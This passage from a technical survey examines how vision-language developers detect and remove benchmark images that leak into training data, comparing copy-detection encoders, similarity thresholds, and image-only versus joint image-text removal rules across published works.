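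During the construction of MONET, matching by web address and hash removed about 21.6 million duplicates, and SSCD then removed another 5.2 million. These were duplicates within the training data, not leaked test images, but they give some idea of how much SSCD adds to methods that take less compute. The simpler methods removed about four-fifths of the total, and most of what they missed was probably the cropped, recoloured or watermarked copies that SSCD is trained to recognise.

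### Charts, documents and scans

The copy-detection models do worse on pictures whose meaning lies in small details. Aubin and colleagues give the example of two bar charts made from the same template, with different titles and unrelated data. SSCD gave them a similarity of 0.92, above the 0.75 at which MONET removes duplicates, but pHash correctly kept them apart because their hashes differed by 20 bits. Both methods failed on two images that combined the same portrait with different quotations. SSCD gave these a similarity of 0.91, and their hashes differed by only four bits.

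SSCD's training explains much of this. Its training edits include pasting text over pictures, so the network learns to treat a picture with added text as the same image. This helps it match a watermarked photograph to the original, but it can also make it match different pages of text. Pizzi and colleagues say that SSCD is imprecise on images made entirely of text, and they found some of the same insensitivity even when they trained without text edits. Both examples from MONET score below the 0.95 threshold that Wiedmann and colleagues use with SSCD, so a stricter threshold helps with them, but it also misses more edited copies.

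CLIP responds to large words in an image, but Tong and colleagues' results on text suggest that it is unreliable for small differences in wording. *ViCo* (2026), which trains a model to reproduce charts, removes training charts with a CLIP ViT-L/14 similarity of 0.88 or more to a test chart. This filter is meant to catch charts with similar layouts as well as copies. For one benchmark of figures from scientific papers, ViCo also uses paper identifiers to remove any training figure from the same paper as a test figure. Where such identifiers exist, matching them avoids having to judge charts by appearance.

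Metzger (2023), in *Training CLIP models on Data from Scientific Papers*, applied Yokoo's model to scientific figures and kept the threshold from DataComp. The filter removed 0.7% of the figures from arXiv and 0.4% of those from PubMed Central. Metzger does not report how many of the removed figures were real copies. Yokoo trained the model on photographs, but many of the figures were graphs and plots, so the error rate from DataComp may not apply.

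Medical images cause similar trouble because scans of the same body part look alike. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) used SigLIP to compare medical test images with 1.85 million figures from biomedical papers. Even at thresholds equivalent to similarities of about 0.98, the method flagged same-view scans of different patients as readily as true duplicates.

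None of these works compares CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and SSCD on charts labelled as copies or as merely similar. The evidence for preferring copy-detection models comes from photographs, so it may not carry over to document benchmarks.

### Using an encoder to make a shortlist

Some pipelines reduce their dependence on any one encoder by limiting what they use it for. *MoLE* (2026) uses DINOv2 only to select benchmark images for closer inspection. The program first discards training images whose file or pixels exactly match a benchmark image. It then computes DINOv2 embeddings for six views of each remaining image: the whole picture, a central crop and four corner crops. For each view, it retrieves the 20 most similar benchmark images.

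The crops partly compensate for DINOv2's weakness on cropped copies. If a benchmark image is the top-left part of a training image, the training image's top-left crop should resemble it more closely than the whole image does. Before discarding a training image with high similarity, the program compares the whole images again. If that comparison is inconclusive, it looks for small local features that appear in both images in a consistent geometric arrangement. Photos of two different dogs on two different beaches should fail this check, even if their embeddings are very similar.

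## Setting the similarity threshold

None of these encoders fully separates copies of test images from different pictures, so any threshold τ misclassifies some images. If τ is too high, edited copies of test images stay in the training data, and if it is too low, the filter removes pictures that only resemble a test image.

The true-positive rate is the share of real matches that score at or above the threshold τ, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-matches that do. Raising τ can lower both rates but never raise either, so a developer who wants fewer false matches will usually miss more real matches.

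The right threshold depends on how the matches are used. In an audit, which measures how much of a benchmark has leaked, every false match inflates the result. A developer filtering a web crawl can tolerate losing some harmless images, because hundreds of millions remain, but each missed copy might raise a benchmark score. A filter should therefore normally use a lower threshold than an audit.

### Error rates on Flickr30k

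Ramos and colleagues set their thresholds using the same 5,000 Flickr30k photographs they used to compare encoders. They counted how often the similarity from CLIP ViT-B/32 reached a given value.

| Threshold | Unaltered copies caught | Altered copies caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 100% | 8% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 100% | 16% | at most 2.08 × 10⁻⁷ |

The paper counts a similarity of 0.98 or more as hard leakage, and one from 0.95 up to 0.98 as soft leakage. It deliberately favours a low false-positive rate, and calls its leakage figures conservative because some copies may have gone undetected. A low false-positive rate suits an audit, but a filter with a threshold of 0.95 would leave 84% of these altered copies in the training data.

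The 8% and 16% figures combine results for every alteration in the test, including inverted colours and 45-degree rotations. Most copies on the web have probably changed less than that, so the filter should catch a larger share of them, but these figures don't show how much larger. The share of all copies caught also depends on how many are unaltered. A threshold of 0.95 would catch about 75% of all copies if 70% were unaltered and the rest resembled those in the test, but 41% if only 30% were unaltered.

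### How an area of 0.98 fits with a catch of 16%

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing. Ramos and colleagues report an area of 0.98 for altered copies, which seems hard to reconcile with a filter that misses 84% of those copies.

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen real match scores higher than a randomly chosen non-match. It depends only on the order of the scores, as did the encoder comparison, which was based on whether the original ranked first. An altered copy with a similarity of 0.85 therefore counts as a success against an unrelated pair at 0.55. An area of 0.98 means that the real match scores higher in 98% of such comparisons, but the copies may still score below a given threshold.

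Lowering the threshold to 0.85 would catch that copy, but it would also produce more false matches. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a search of LAION's 407 million images would return about 4 million false matches for every test image. A filter needs a much lower rate, but nearly all of the area under the ROC curve comes from rates of 1% or higher, so two encoders with the same area could perform very differently as filters.

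### Applying the Flickr30k rate to LAION

Ramos and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 2.08 × 10⁻⁷ but don't say whether it is a share of queries or of pairs. It must be a share of pairs, because if even one of the 5,000 queries had a false match, the rate per query would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, about a thousand times higher. Each query has 31,782 non-matching images, so one pass through the queries produces 158.9 million non-matching pairs, and 33 false matches among them would give the reported rate.

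If the same rate held for LAION, each test image would have an average of

407,000,000 × 2.08 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 85 false matches

and the search would flag almost every test image. Yet Ramos and colleagues found matches in LAION for only 1.81% of Flickr30k's images at the same threshold. Even if all of these matches were false, and false matches fell at random, the rate would be about 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per pair, more than 4,000 times lower than the rate within Flickr30k.

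False matches could be concentrated on a few test images that each have thousands of lookalikes. But the roughly 575 flagged images would each need about 4,700 false matches to bring the average to 85. The approximate search of LAION may also have missed some pairs, but it would have had to miss nearly all of them to explain the gap.

A more likely explanation is that Flickr30k's photographs resemble one another. They show everyday scenes and come from one website, whereas a random LAION image might be a logo or a product shot. Some of the false matches may be near-duplicates within Flickr30k, because the test accepted only the query's own original as correct. The measured rate applies to pairs within Flickr30k and can be far too high or too low for another collection. Chest X-rays, for example, resemble each other much more than holiday photographs do.

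There were also no false matches at 0.98, but Flickr30k is too small to rule them out in a larger collection. When an event does not occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n (the rule of three). For the 158.9 million pairs in Flickr30k, this limit is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, or nearly eight false matches per test image in a collection the size of LAION.

A filter can tolerate more false matches than an audit. Suppose the rate of 2.08 × 10⁻⁷ did hold for LAION, and a developer filtered the dataset against ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each training image would have about a 1% chance of a false match, so the filter would wrongly remove roughly 4 million images. The developer would still have 99% of the data, whereas that many false matches would make an audit worthless.

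### Published thresholds

Other projects have chosen quite different values. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the short-video company Kuaishou checked training data for its vision-language model Keye-VL against 29 benchmarks. In the later stages of training, Kuaishou removed items whose images had a CLIP similarity above 0.98 to a benchmark image and whose texts were also similar. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a project that builds data and models for detecting unsafe content, used CLIP to remove near-duplicates within its own image collection, not to protect a benchmark.

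| Work | Encoder | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* | CLIP, version not named | 0.98 | Remove training items, if the text also matches |
| Ramos and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.98 and 0.95 | Measure hard and soft leakage |
| *SafeAtlas-VL* | CLIP | 0.95 | Remove duplicates within a dataset |
| *ViCo* | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.88 | Remove training charts with similar layouts |
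| *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* | SigLIP, two versions | 0.982 and 0.985 | Flag test images with close neighbours |
| *20/20 Vision Language Models* | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.95, or at least 0.995 where a benchmark has no usable text | Remove training items, normally only if the text also matches |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | SSCD | 0.95 | Flag training images and find duplicates |
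| *ViCLIP-OT* | SSCD | 0.8 | Remove evaluation images |
| *MONET* | SSCD | 0.75 | Remove duplicates within a dataset |
| Metzger, following *DataComp* | Yokoo's model | 0.604169 | Remove training images |

*MoLE* is not in the table because it retrieves a fixed number of candidates instead of applying a similarity threshold.

Works that use the same encoder set different thresholds partly because they filter for different purposes. ViCLIP-OT removed test images rather than training images because its training set was already small. This left only 157 of KTVIC's 558 test images, which raises the standard error of a score near 50% from about 2 percentage points to 4. To compensate, ViCLIP-OT also tested on the 1,305 images that remained in KTVIC's training split after filtering. False matches are harmful in this setting because each one removes a valid image from a small benchmark.

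Removing duplicates within a dataset can also group images whose similarity is below the threshold. SafeAtlas-VL joins matching images into connected groups and keeps the best image from each. If A matches B and B matches C, all three are grouped, even if A and C do not match. At a threshold of 0.95, two matching embeddings can be up to 18.2° apart, so A and C can be up to 36.4° apart, a similarity of only 0.805. Longer chains can join images that are even less alike. A test-set filter avoids this because it compares each training image directly with the test images.

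A threshold of 0.95 can refer to a measure other than cosine similarity. For the earlier stage of training, Kuaishou compared perceptual hashes by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of positions where both hashes have a 1 divided by the number where at least one does. A match needs a value above 0.95. A standard 64-bit pHash has 32 ones, because half of its values lie above the median. If two such hashes share 31 of these positions, their Jaccard similarity is 31/33, or 0.94, which is too low. Only identical standard hashes would therefore match, although Kuaishou presents the check as a way to find partial crops and local edits.

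### Why thresholds cannot be compared across encoders

An encoder's similarities depend partly on how much all of its embeddings have in common. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of a shared part, with squared length c, and an individual part at right angles to it. If r is the cosine similarity of two images' individual parts, the similarity of the full embeddings is

c + (1 − c)r

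Suppose all of an encoder's embeddings share a component that contributes c to the cosine similarity of any pair, and r is the cosine similarity of the pair's remaining parts. With c = 0, a pair with r = 0.6 has a similarity of 0.6. With c = 0.9, the same pair has a similarity of 0.96, and even a pair with r = 0 has a similarity of 0.9. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore be very strict for the first encoder and fairly loose for the second.

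DataComp used similarity thresholds of about 0.96 for CLIP and about 0.60 for Yokoo's model. Yokoo's correction removes some of what similar images share, so it tends to lower their similarity scores.

Yokoo's model also found far more of the copies, which a shared part can't explain. The formula changes every similarity but keeps the pairs in the same order, so a suitable threshold would recover exactly the same matches. The two encoders must also have ranked the pairs differently. A threshold for one encoder may therefore have no equivalent for another that flags the same images.

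The right threshold also depends on what counts as a match. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of leakage in face recognition, describes how the builders of the WebFace260M dataset removed overlap with benchmarks at a similarity of 0.7. Their encoder recognises people, so two different photographs of the same person are supposed to match, which would be a false match in a filter for copied images.

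### Charts above the threshold and drawings below it

Even with one encoder and one purpose, a single threshold can be too low for some images and too high for others. Wiedmann and colleagues show this with examples near their SSCD threshold of 0.95. Their filter correctly matched photographs with slight crops or changes in brightness. It also wrongly matched charts that shared a template but had different numbers, which scored just above 0.95, and missed matching hand drawings, which scored just below it.

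Raising the threshold would separate more of the charts but miss more drawings, and lowering it would do the reverse. Wiedmann and colleagues tuned the threshold by hand and chose 0.95 as a compromise between the two errors. They describe this as a conservative choice meant to reduce false positives.

The same threshold applies to finding duplicates and to decontamination, although a false match has different consequences in each. Questions about duplicate images may be combined into one conversation. If the program mistakes two different charts for duplicates, a question about the first chart's numbers could end up attached to the second, and the model would learn a wrong answer. A false match during decontamination only removes a chart from the training data. The strict threshold therefore makes more sense for combining questions than for protecting a benchmark, where failing to catch a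 training image that matches a test image is the worse error.

One solution is to sort images by type and give charts a higher threshold than drawings. This requires a reliable way to sort them and enough examples of each type to set its threshold.

### Ways to choose a threshold

The simplest method is to sample pairs of images from narrow ranges of similarity, such as 0.90 to 0.92, and check by eye how many are real copies. The samples should include pairs below the proposed threshold, because checking only flagged pairs reveals false matches but not missed copies. By the rule of three, if all 100 pairs in a sample are real copies, up to about 3% of the pairs in that range could still be false matches.

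With a small benchmark, people can check every candidate. *Contamination at the Operating Point* describes a face-recognition audit in which Wu and colleagues used a separate encoder to find the training images nearest to each test image, then labelled every candidate pair by hand. The encoder determined which pairs they saw, but they did not need a threshold to decide which were matches.

Developers can measure both error rates using labelled pairs. They can create these by altering known images, as Ramos and colleagues did, or use an existing collection, as DataComp did with the Image Similarity Challenge. The result depends on how closely the labelled pairs resemble those in the real search. DataComp's threshold of 0.604169 was meant to give 90% precision, meaning that 90% of flagged pairs would be real copies, but precision falls as the search gets larger. In the challenge, finding 80%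 of the 10,000 copies at 90% precision means about 8,000 real matches and 890 false ones. With ten times as many unrelated images and the same number of copies, there would be about 8,900 false matches, and precision would fall to 47%. The threshold's six decimal places are therefore little indication of how accurate it will be on other data.

Another approach is to measure the similarity between images that are presumably not copies, and set the threshold so that few of them exceed it. A cut-off set relative to the similarity among ImageNet's own images follows the same idea. *Contamination at the Operating Point* replaces hand-chosen thresholds with one calibrated this way. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* took 5,000 figures from its collection of 1.85 million, found each one's nearest neighbour among all the others, and set the threshold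 so that only 1% of the 5,000 had a neighbour similar enough to exceed it.

This partly solves the problem with the Flickr30k rate, because the search compares each sampled figure with the full collection, so the 1% is a rate per image that already accounts for the number of comparisons. The threshold also worked as intended on two control sets. With the larger version of SigLIP, it flagged 0.9% of the radiology images in VQA-RAD, a medical benchmark with images from another source, and none of 2,000 paintings.

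On another medical benchmark, SLAKE, the smaller version of SigLIP flagged 19.8% of the images and the larger one 4.2%. A manual check of 20 flagged images found scans of different patients, with at most one possible copy. SLAKE's scans probably resemble the closest figures in the collection more than a typical figure resembles its own nearest neighbour. The 1% rate applies only to test images about as distinctive as the calibration sample. If more than 1% of the sampled figures had an exact copy elsewhere in the collection, the threshold would instead rise to almost 1, and the filter would miss edited copies.

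A developer can also leave the final decision to another check, such as MoLE's comparison of local features. MoLE extracts up to 2,500 distinctive points from each image. It pairs a point with its closest counterpart in the other image only if the distance between their descriptions is less than 0.75 times the distance to the next closest. It then searches for one geometric transformation that lines up the paired points to within four pixels. These settings are also thresholds, but a four-pixel error is easier to interpret than a cosine similarity. The check should work well on photographs, which make up most of the benchmarks MoLE protects, but would probably be less useful for charts made from the same template, because their axes and labels would line up even if the data differed.

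In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, DatologyAI adjusts its thresholds for individual benchmarks. It normally uses an image threshold of 0.95 and tunes the text threshold by trying a range of values and having a language model judge samples of the flagged pairs. Some benchmarks, including the RefCOCO family and most tests of scene and spatial understanding, have no text distinctive enough to confirm a match. For these, DatologyAI uses only the image threshold and raises it to at least 0.995. This keeps training images that merely look similar to test images, but it probably limits the filter to exact or almost exact copies. A cropped or rotated test image could easily fall below such a strict threshold, because DINOv2 handles crops and geometric changes poorly.

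## Deciding what to remove: image matches, text matches or both

After using a similarity threshold to find matching images, the developer must decide which training items to delete. Suppose a benchmark shows a photograph of a beach and asks "What color is the striped ball?", with the answer "Blue". An image-only rule deletes every training item that contains this photograph, while a joint rule deletes only those whose text also matches the test item's text.

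| Training text beside the same photograph | Image-only rule | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|
| "What color is the striped ball?" "Blue" | Remove | Remove |
| "blue striped ball", with the ball's position | Remove | Keep |
| "How many people are swimming?" "Four" | Remove | Keep |

Supporters of joint rules want to keep items like the third, which gives the model practice at counting but contains no information about the ball. A joint rule also keeps the second item, which is harder to justify because that item contains the answer.

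### The case for removing every image match

The striped ball example comes from *12-in-1* (Lu, Goswami and colleagues, 2019), an early attempt to deal with this problem. Lu and colleagues trained one model on 12 datasets covering question answering, caption matching, finding a described object, and checking statements against pictures. The datasets shared many images. Every RefCOCO test image was also in the training or validation data of VQA 2.0, and 98% of Flickr30k's test images were in the training or validation data of SNLI-VE, a dataset for judging whether a statement follows from a picture. A model that had learned to find the "blue striped ball" in one task could have an unfair advantage if it had to name the ball's colour in another. Lu and colleagues therefore removed every test image from the training and validation data of all 12 tasks, whatever text came with it.

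A caption such as "a child throws a blue ball" can reveal the answer to a test question without resembling the question. Developers can't list every such caption in advance, but deleting the matching training image removes any text attached to it. It also keeps the model from seeing the test image during training. Ramos and colleagues likewise count a shared image as leakage without checking its text.

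An obvious drawback is the loss of training data, about 11% on average across the 12 datasets. Lu and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, once on the full data and once on the cleaned data, and the average score fell from 67.25 to 67.03. Each model trained on only one dataset, and no dataset's training data contained its own test images, so the cleaning removed only images that overlapped with other tasks' tests. The drop of 0.22 points is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect of losing that data. Results for single tasks varied more. RefCOCO+ lost 1.6 points, while GQA, a question-answering dataset, gained 0.9, so some of these differences are probably noise.

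Some benchmarks have no useful text to compare. *ViCo* trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart, so the instruction is much the same for every test item and only the chart changes. Besides its CLIP filter, ViCo deletes any training chart whose file is identical to a test chart's or whose perceptual hash differs by four bits or fewer. From a pool of about 60,000 charts, these checks removed 154 because of the benchmark ChartMimic, 50 because of Plot2Code and none because of RealChart2Code. None of the files were identical. Some of the 204 may have been different charts with a similar layout, but losing them hardly matters because all 204 make up only a third of a percent of the data.

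### The case for also requiring a text match

DatologyAI argues in *20/20 Vision Language Models* that removing examples based on image matches alone discards good data, because dataset builders often write new questions for existing images. The loss is greatest for popular sources like COCO. A developer who applies this rule to enough benchmarks could lose a large share of the best-annotated photographs.

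A text check also corrects some of the encoder's mistakes, such as matching different charts made from the same template. The charts' questions and answers will usually differ, so a rule that requires both the image and the text to match keeps the training chart. Wiedmann and colleagues released FineVision unfiltered partly because an image match alone doesn't establish contamination.

Some evidence suggests that the text accompanying an image matters. Radford and colleagues found a large overlap between CLIP's training data and Country211, a benchmark for identifying the country where a photograph was taken. The overlap raised CLIP's accuracy by only 0.2%, and the text beside the duplicates often didn't mention the location. This is only one benchmark, and captions that named the country might have helped a lot more.

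*What Should We Remove?* (2026) finds a similar difficulty in problem sets for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that rewards a model for answers a program can check. Many of these problems are built on templates, with the same scenario but different numbers. At permissive similarity thresholds, most of the sampled removals were not contamination. The more reliable policy removed the top tier of matches automatically and had a language model judge each ambiguous one. This supports looking at what a match contains before deleting it, but it doesn't settle whether a test photograph with a new question is harmless.

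What to remove depends partly on how much seeing the image raises a score, which has to be measured, and partly on what the score is for. If a benchmark is supposed to estimate accuracy on new photographs, a test photograph in the training data is a problem even if the model has never seen the question. If the benchmark is supposed to test whether a model can read charts, and the developer only wants to rule out memorised answers, it is easier to defend removing only examples that match in both image and text. But the text check still has to catch reworded answers, and existing checks are not very good at that.

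### Keye-VL's two rules

According to the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report*, Kuaishou removed items based on image matches alone during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. During post-training, when the model learns to follow instructions and reason, Kuaishou removed items only if the text matched too. The report cites the volume of data as the reason for the simpler method in pre-training.

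The pre-training check works as follows:

1. Compute a 64-bit perceptual hash for each image and list the positions that hold a 1.
2. Use MinHash, a method for finding similar sets, to put images with similar lists into the same group.
3. Within each group, compute the Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair of lists.
4. Remove a training item if the similarity to a benchmark image is above 0.95. One matching image is enough to remove an item with several images.

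MinHash shuffles all the positions at random and records which position in each list comes first. Take the short lists {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 6}. Between them they contain five positions, each equally likely to come first after a shuffle, and the two lists give the same result only if it is one of the three they share. The chance is 3/5, which is also their Jaccard similarity. After many shuffles, similar lists agree on most results, so a program can find them without comparing every pair of images. (The technical report mentions "128-bit permutation hashing", which probably means 128 shuffles.)

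The last step is very strict because it accepts only identical standard hashes, so Kuaishou's image-only rule should remove very little data but will miss most cropped copies. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which removes duplicates from two image collections, also accepts hashes that differ by two bits.

In post-training, Kuaishou compares each image-question pair with the items in 29 benchmarks, which cover visual mathematics, general understanding, charts, documents, and robustness and hallucination. It compares the images using CLIP's image encoder and the texts using CLIP's text encoder. It removes the pair if the image similarity is above 0.98 and the text similarity is above 0.50.

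The text threshold looks low, since two unrelated questions might easily score above 0.50. If most unrelated pairs do, the rule is close to an image-only rule and deletes much of what a joint rule is supposed to keep. Kuaishou says the two thresholds preserve the diversity of the data, but doesn't report how many image matches were kept because their text was different.

It does report how many samples it flagged in five public datasets:

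| Training dataset | Stage | MMBench | MMMU | AI2D | MMStar | MathVista | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity Onevision | Pre-training | 3,459 | 331 | 902 | 3,056 | 2,827 | 826 |
| MMInstruct-QA | Pre-training | 1,349 | 17 | 0 | 265 | 0 | 1 |
| MMEvol | Pre-training | 1,842 | 140 | 645 | 1,041 | 750 | 380 |
| MM-Eureka | Post-training | 2,127 | 0 | 1 | 596 | 616 | 110 |
| MMPR | Post-training | 10,947 | not given | 1,186 | 2,009 | 3,143 | 1,044 |

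These are counts of training samples, not of leaked test questions. For example, 10,947 samples in MMPR matched something in MMBench. If one benchmark picture appears in MMPR with 20 questions and all of them pass the text check, it adds 20 to the count, so a dataset could reach a high count by repeating a handful of test pictures many times. This is how Infinity Onevision can have 3,056 samples that match MMStar, which has only 1,500 questions.

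Adding up a row would also be misleading. MMStar took its questions from older benchmarks, including MMBench and AI2D, so the same training sample can appear in several columns. The first three rows can't be compared with the last two, because Kuaishou used different rules for the two groups.

Kuaishou's argument that developers should avoid the datasets with substantial leakage seems too strong. The technical report itself describes how to remove the flagged samples, and developers can't work out from the counts alone what share of each dataset they would lose.

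### DatologyAI's image gate and text gate

DatologyAI compares texts word by word instead of with embeddings. Its procedure in *20/20 Vision Language Models* has two gates, and a training item has to pass both before DatologyAI removes it:

1. Compute the DINOv2 embedding of every image and find the training item's highest similarity to any test image. If the similarity is below 0.95, keep the item.
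2. Join the question and answer of each item into one text, remove image tags and speaker labels, convert everything to lower case and collapse repeated spaces.
3. Split the text into overlapping sequences of four words, or three words if the test item has fewer than ten.
4. Compute the share of the test item's sequences that also appear in the training item. If it is at least 0.8 for any test item, remove the training item.

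If N(e) is the set of word sequences in test item e and N(x) is the set in training item x, the share is

C(e → x) = |N(e) ∩ N(x)| / |N(e)|

The test text "what color is the striped ball blue" has seven words, so the procedure uses three-word sequences. There are five: "what color is", "color is the", "is the striped", "the striped ball" and "striped ball blue". Here is how the rule treats four training items with the same photograph, ignoring punctuation:

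| Training text | Sequences shared | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-word solution that begins "What color is the striped ball? Blue" | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | Remove |
| "What color is the striped towel? Green" | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | Keep |
| "Which color is the ball with stripes? Blue" | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | Keep |
| "blue striped ball" | 0 of 5 | 0 | Keep |

DatologyAI intends the first two decisions. The rule keeps the other two training items, although both reveal the answer. Lu and colleagues used the last one as an example to argue for removing every image match.

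The formula divides by the number of sequences in the test item because training items are often much longer. The 100-word solution has up to 98 three-word sequences, so dividing by that number would give about 5%, even though the solution contains the whole test question and its answer. DatologyAI notes that training documents routinely include a test question and answer inside a longer chain of reasoning.

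Including the answer helps separate questions with the same template. "How many bars are shown?" has three sequences, and every training item with that question shares all three. If the test answer is "five", including it adds a fourth sequence, "are shown five". An item about a chart with six bars then shares only three of the four, or 0.75, which is just below the threshold.

The procedure checks the text of every test item, not just the one with the nearest image, because a benchmark can have several questions about one picture, as AI2D does with its science diagrams. If a training item contains a leaked diagram, all the test items with that diagram are equally near, and the program may pick one with a different question. Checking only that item would miss an exact copy of another question about the same diagram.

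However, DatologyAI's published algorithm can remove training examples that aren't contaminated by the company's own definition. DatologyAI defines contamination as an image match and a text match with the same test item, but the algorithm lets the two matches come from different items. For example, it removes a training chart that resembles test chart A if the training chart's question and answer match those of test chart B. DatologyAI says it prefers false positives to missed leaks, and these mistakes only lose some data. The algorithm could avoid them by comparing each training example's text only with the text of test items whose images match the training image.

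DatologyAI lowers the text threshold for what it calls "fact-dump contamination" and "instruction-template walls". These names appear to refer to training texts that list facts about a picture without repeating the question, and to test prompts made up mostly of standard instructions. In both cases, a real leak could share fewer text sequences with the test example than usual. DatologyAI supports joint rules but can't apply one to benchmarks without usable text, such as RefCOCO and the pointing benchmark PixMo, so it uses its stricter image-only rule for those.

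The whole procedure removed 0.19% of the training documents for matching one or more of 62 evaluations. In a corpus of 10 million documents, roughly the size of DatologyAI's baseline dataset, that would be about 19,000. Documents matching VQA v2 made up 0.071% of the corpus, those matching MathVista 0.064% and those matching OCR-VQA 0.025%. The shares for all the benchmarks add up to slightly more than 0.19% because one document can match several of them.

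The 0.19% removed is far less than the 11% that Lu and colleagues removed, but their datasets shared many more images, so the text gate explains only part of the difference. There is no figure for how many documents passed the image gate but stayed in because of their text. Without it, we can't tell from the share removed how many test images are still in the training data.

### Removing test items instead

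A developer can also remove the matching items from the benchmark instead of the training data. After training, this is the only way to get a clean score without retraining.

*ViCLIP-OT* removed test images rather than training images, to preserve its training set of only 9,088 images. It kept 157 of KTVIC's 558 test images and 1,305 of the 3,769 images in KTVIC's training split, which it used as a second test set.

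It isn't clear that deleting the 401 test images was better than deleting their copies from the training data. If each image had one copy there, deleting the copies would have removed about 4% of the training set and kept the whole test set. Protecting the second test set as well would have removed much more, up to about 32% of the training set in total on the same assumption.

With 157 images, each image accounts for 0.64 percentage points of the score. ViCLIP-OT tested models on picking the right caption for each image. The SigLIP baseline scored 71.97% (113 images), and ViSigLIP-OT, which uses the new training method, scored 71.34% (112 images). On the larger set of 1,305 images, ViSigLIP-OT led by 39.62% to 35.48%, an improvement the small test didn't show.

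Deleting test images also makes retrieval easier, because the model has fewer wrong candidates. The CLIP baseline ranked the right image first for 50.3% of captions when there were 157 images, but for only 21.1% when there were 1,305. The two sets contain different pictures, which may explain some of the gap. But random guessing would still put the right image in the top ten 6.4% of the time with 157 candidates, and 1.8% with 558. A score on the reduced KTVIC therefore isn't comparable with a published score on the full test set, even if the other model had no leakage.

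The items that remain are not a random sample either. *WasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting waste in images, removed 26 test images from one of its datasets because their perceptual hashes were identical to those of training or validation images. The detection score rose from 0.914 to 0.926. If the model had memorised the leaked images, removing them should have lowered the score, so these 26 were probably harder than average. *WasteBench* concludes that the duplicates did not inflate the score, but the change combines the effect of leakage with the difficulty of the removed images.

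Which test items count as clean also depends on the training data. Two teams with different training sets will delete different test items, so their scores come from different tests. To compare their models fairly, they would have to score both on the items that appear in neither training set.

*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) describes inconsistent handling of overlap in WSI-VQA, a set of questions about microscope slides. SlideChat's developers noticed that the model's training data overlapped with the test set, so they filtered the test set and reported 60.1% on the filtered version. The developers of several later models, including WSI-LLaVA and CPath-Omni, reported scores on the unfiltered test set without mentioning the overlap. A table that combines these scores compares results from two different tests, and the team that cleaned its test set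 is likely to look worse as a result. For this reason, Lu and colleagues left their test sets unmodified and removed training images instead.

Reporting two scores avoids much of the problem. Radford and colleagues left CLIP's training data unchanged and split each test set into Overlap, the images that matched a training image, and Clean, the rest. They then compared accuracy on the full set with accuracy on Clean. Readers can compare the full score with other published results and use the Clean score to see how the model does without the known matches. Radford and colleagues warn that Overlap and Clean may differ in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole gap between the scores. For KTVIC, this would mean reporting one score on all 558 images and another on the remaining 157.

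## How much overlap is found, and what it does to scores

Searches of web-scale training data typically find matches for a few per cent of a benchmark's images. Ramos and colleagues searched LAION-400M for images from five benchmarks, using the thresholds they had tested on Flickr30k, and counted identical and near-identical images together.

| Benchmark | Share of test images with a match in LAION |
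|---|---|
| OpenImages | 10.67% |
| TextCaps | 9.60% |
| ImageNet | 4.64% |
| COCO | 4.59% |
| Flickr30k | 1.81% |

Identical images account for less than half of this overlap, and for at most about 3% of any benchmark. TextCaps takes its images from OpenImages, so the two highest rates reflect the same overlap.

Curated datasets also overlap with their own test sets. About 3.4% of ImageNet's validation images have an identical or near-identical image in the training split, and around 3% of COCO's 2017 validation images have a near-identical one. TextCaps has the lowest rate, at 0.69%, with no identical images.

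### Shares of test images and shares of training images

These rates are shares of a benchmark, but other works report the share of the training data that a filter flags, which can be very different for the same overlap. For example, 2,281 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 4.56%, matched images in LAION. If each had ten copies among LAION's 407 million images, the copies would make up less than 0.006% of the training data.

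The share of test images that have matches in the training data limits how much leakage can change a score. DatologyAI's 0.19% is a different measure, the share of training images that a filter would remove. Converting one share to the other requires knowing how many copies of each test image are in the training data.

### Why measured rates disagree

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, also searched LAION-400M for ImageNet's validation images. They found near-duplicates for 70 of the 50,000 (0.14%), while Ramos and colleagues found 2,281.

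The two searches used different versions of CLIP, and perhaps different thresholds. Mayilvahanan and colleagues required a distance below 0.05 between embeddings, but don't say which kind of distance. If they meant one minus the cosine similarity, the threshold is a similarity of 0.95, the same as Ramos and colleagues' looser threshold. If they meant straight-line distance, the threshold is a similarity of about 0.999, which is much stricter.

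A stricter threshold doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When both teams searched ImageNet's own training split, their counts were fairly close, at 1,336 and 1,680, so something specific to the LAION search probably caused most of the disagreement. One possible cause is that Ramos and colleagues rescaled their test images for LAION, which may have added blank bars that falsely matched other padded pictures. Without a manual check of a random sample of the matches, ImageNet's leakage rate in LAION is uncertain by a factor of about 30.

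A manual check can greatly reduce the overlap found. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) used Yokoo's model with DataComp's threshold for its audit. The search returned 1,195 candidate pairs, but the manual check found real copies of only 15 of the 25,417 evaluation images. Precision could be somewhat higher than 15 in 1,195, since some evaluation images may appear in several pairs, but it was far below the 90% that DataComp intended.

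Removing the 15 images changed the average retrieval scores of three models by at most 0.02 points. Those 15 were only 0.06% of the images, so removing them couldn't have changed the averages much.

### How far matched images can move a score

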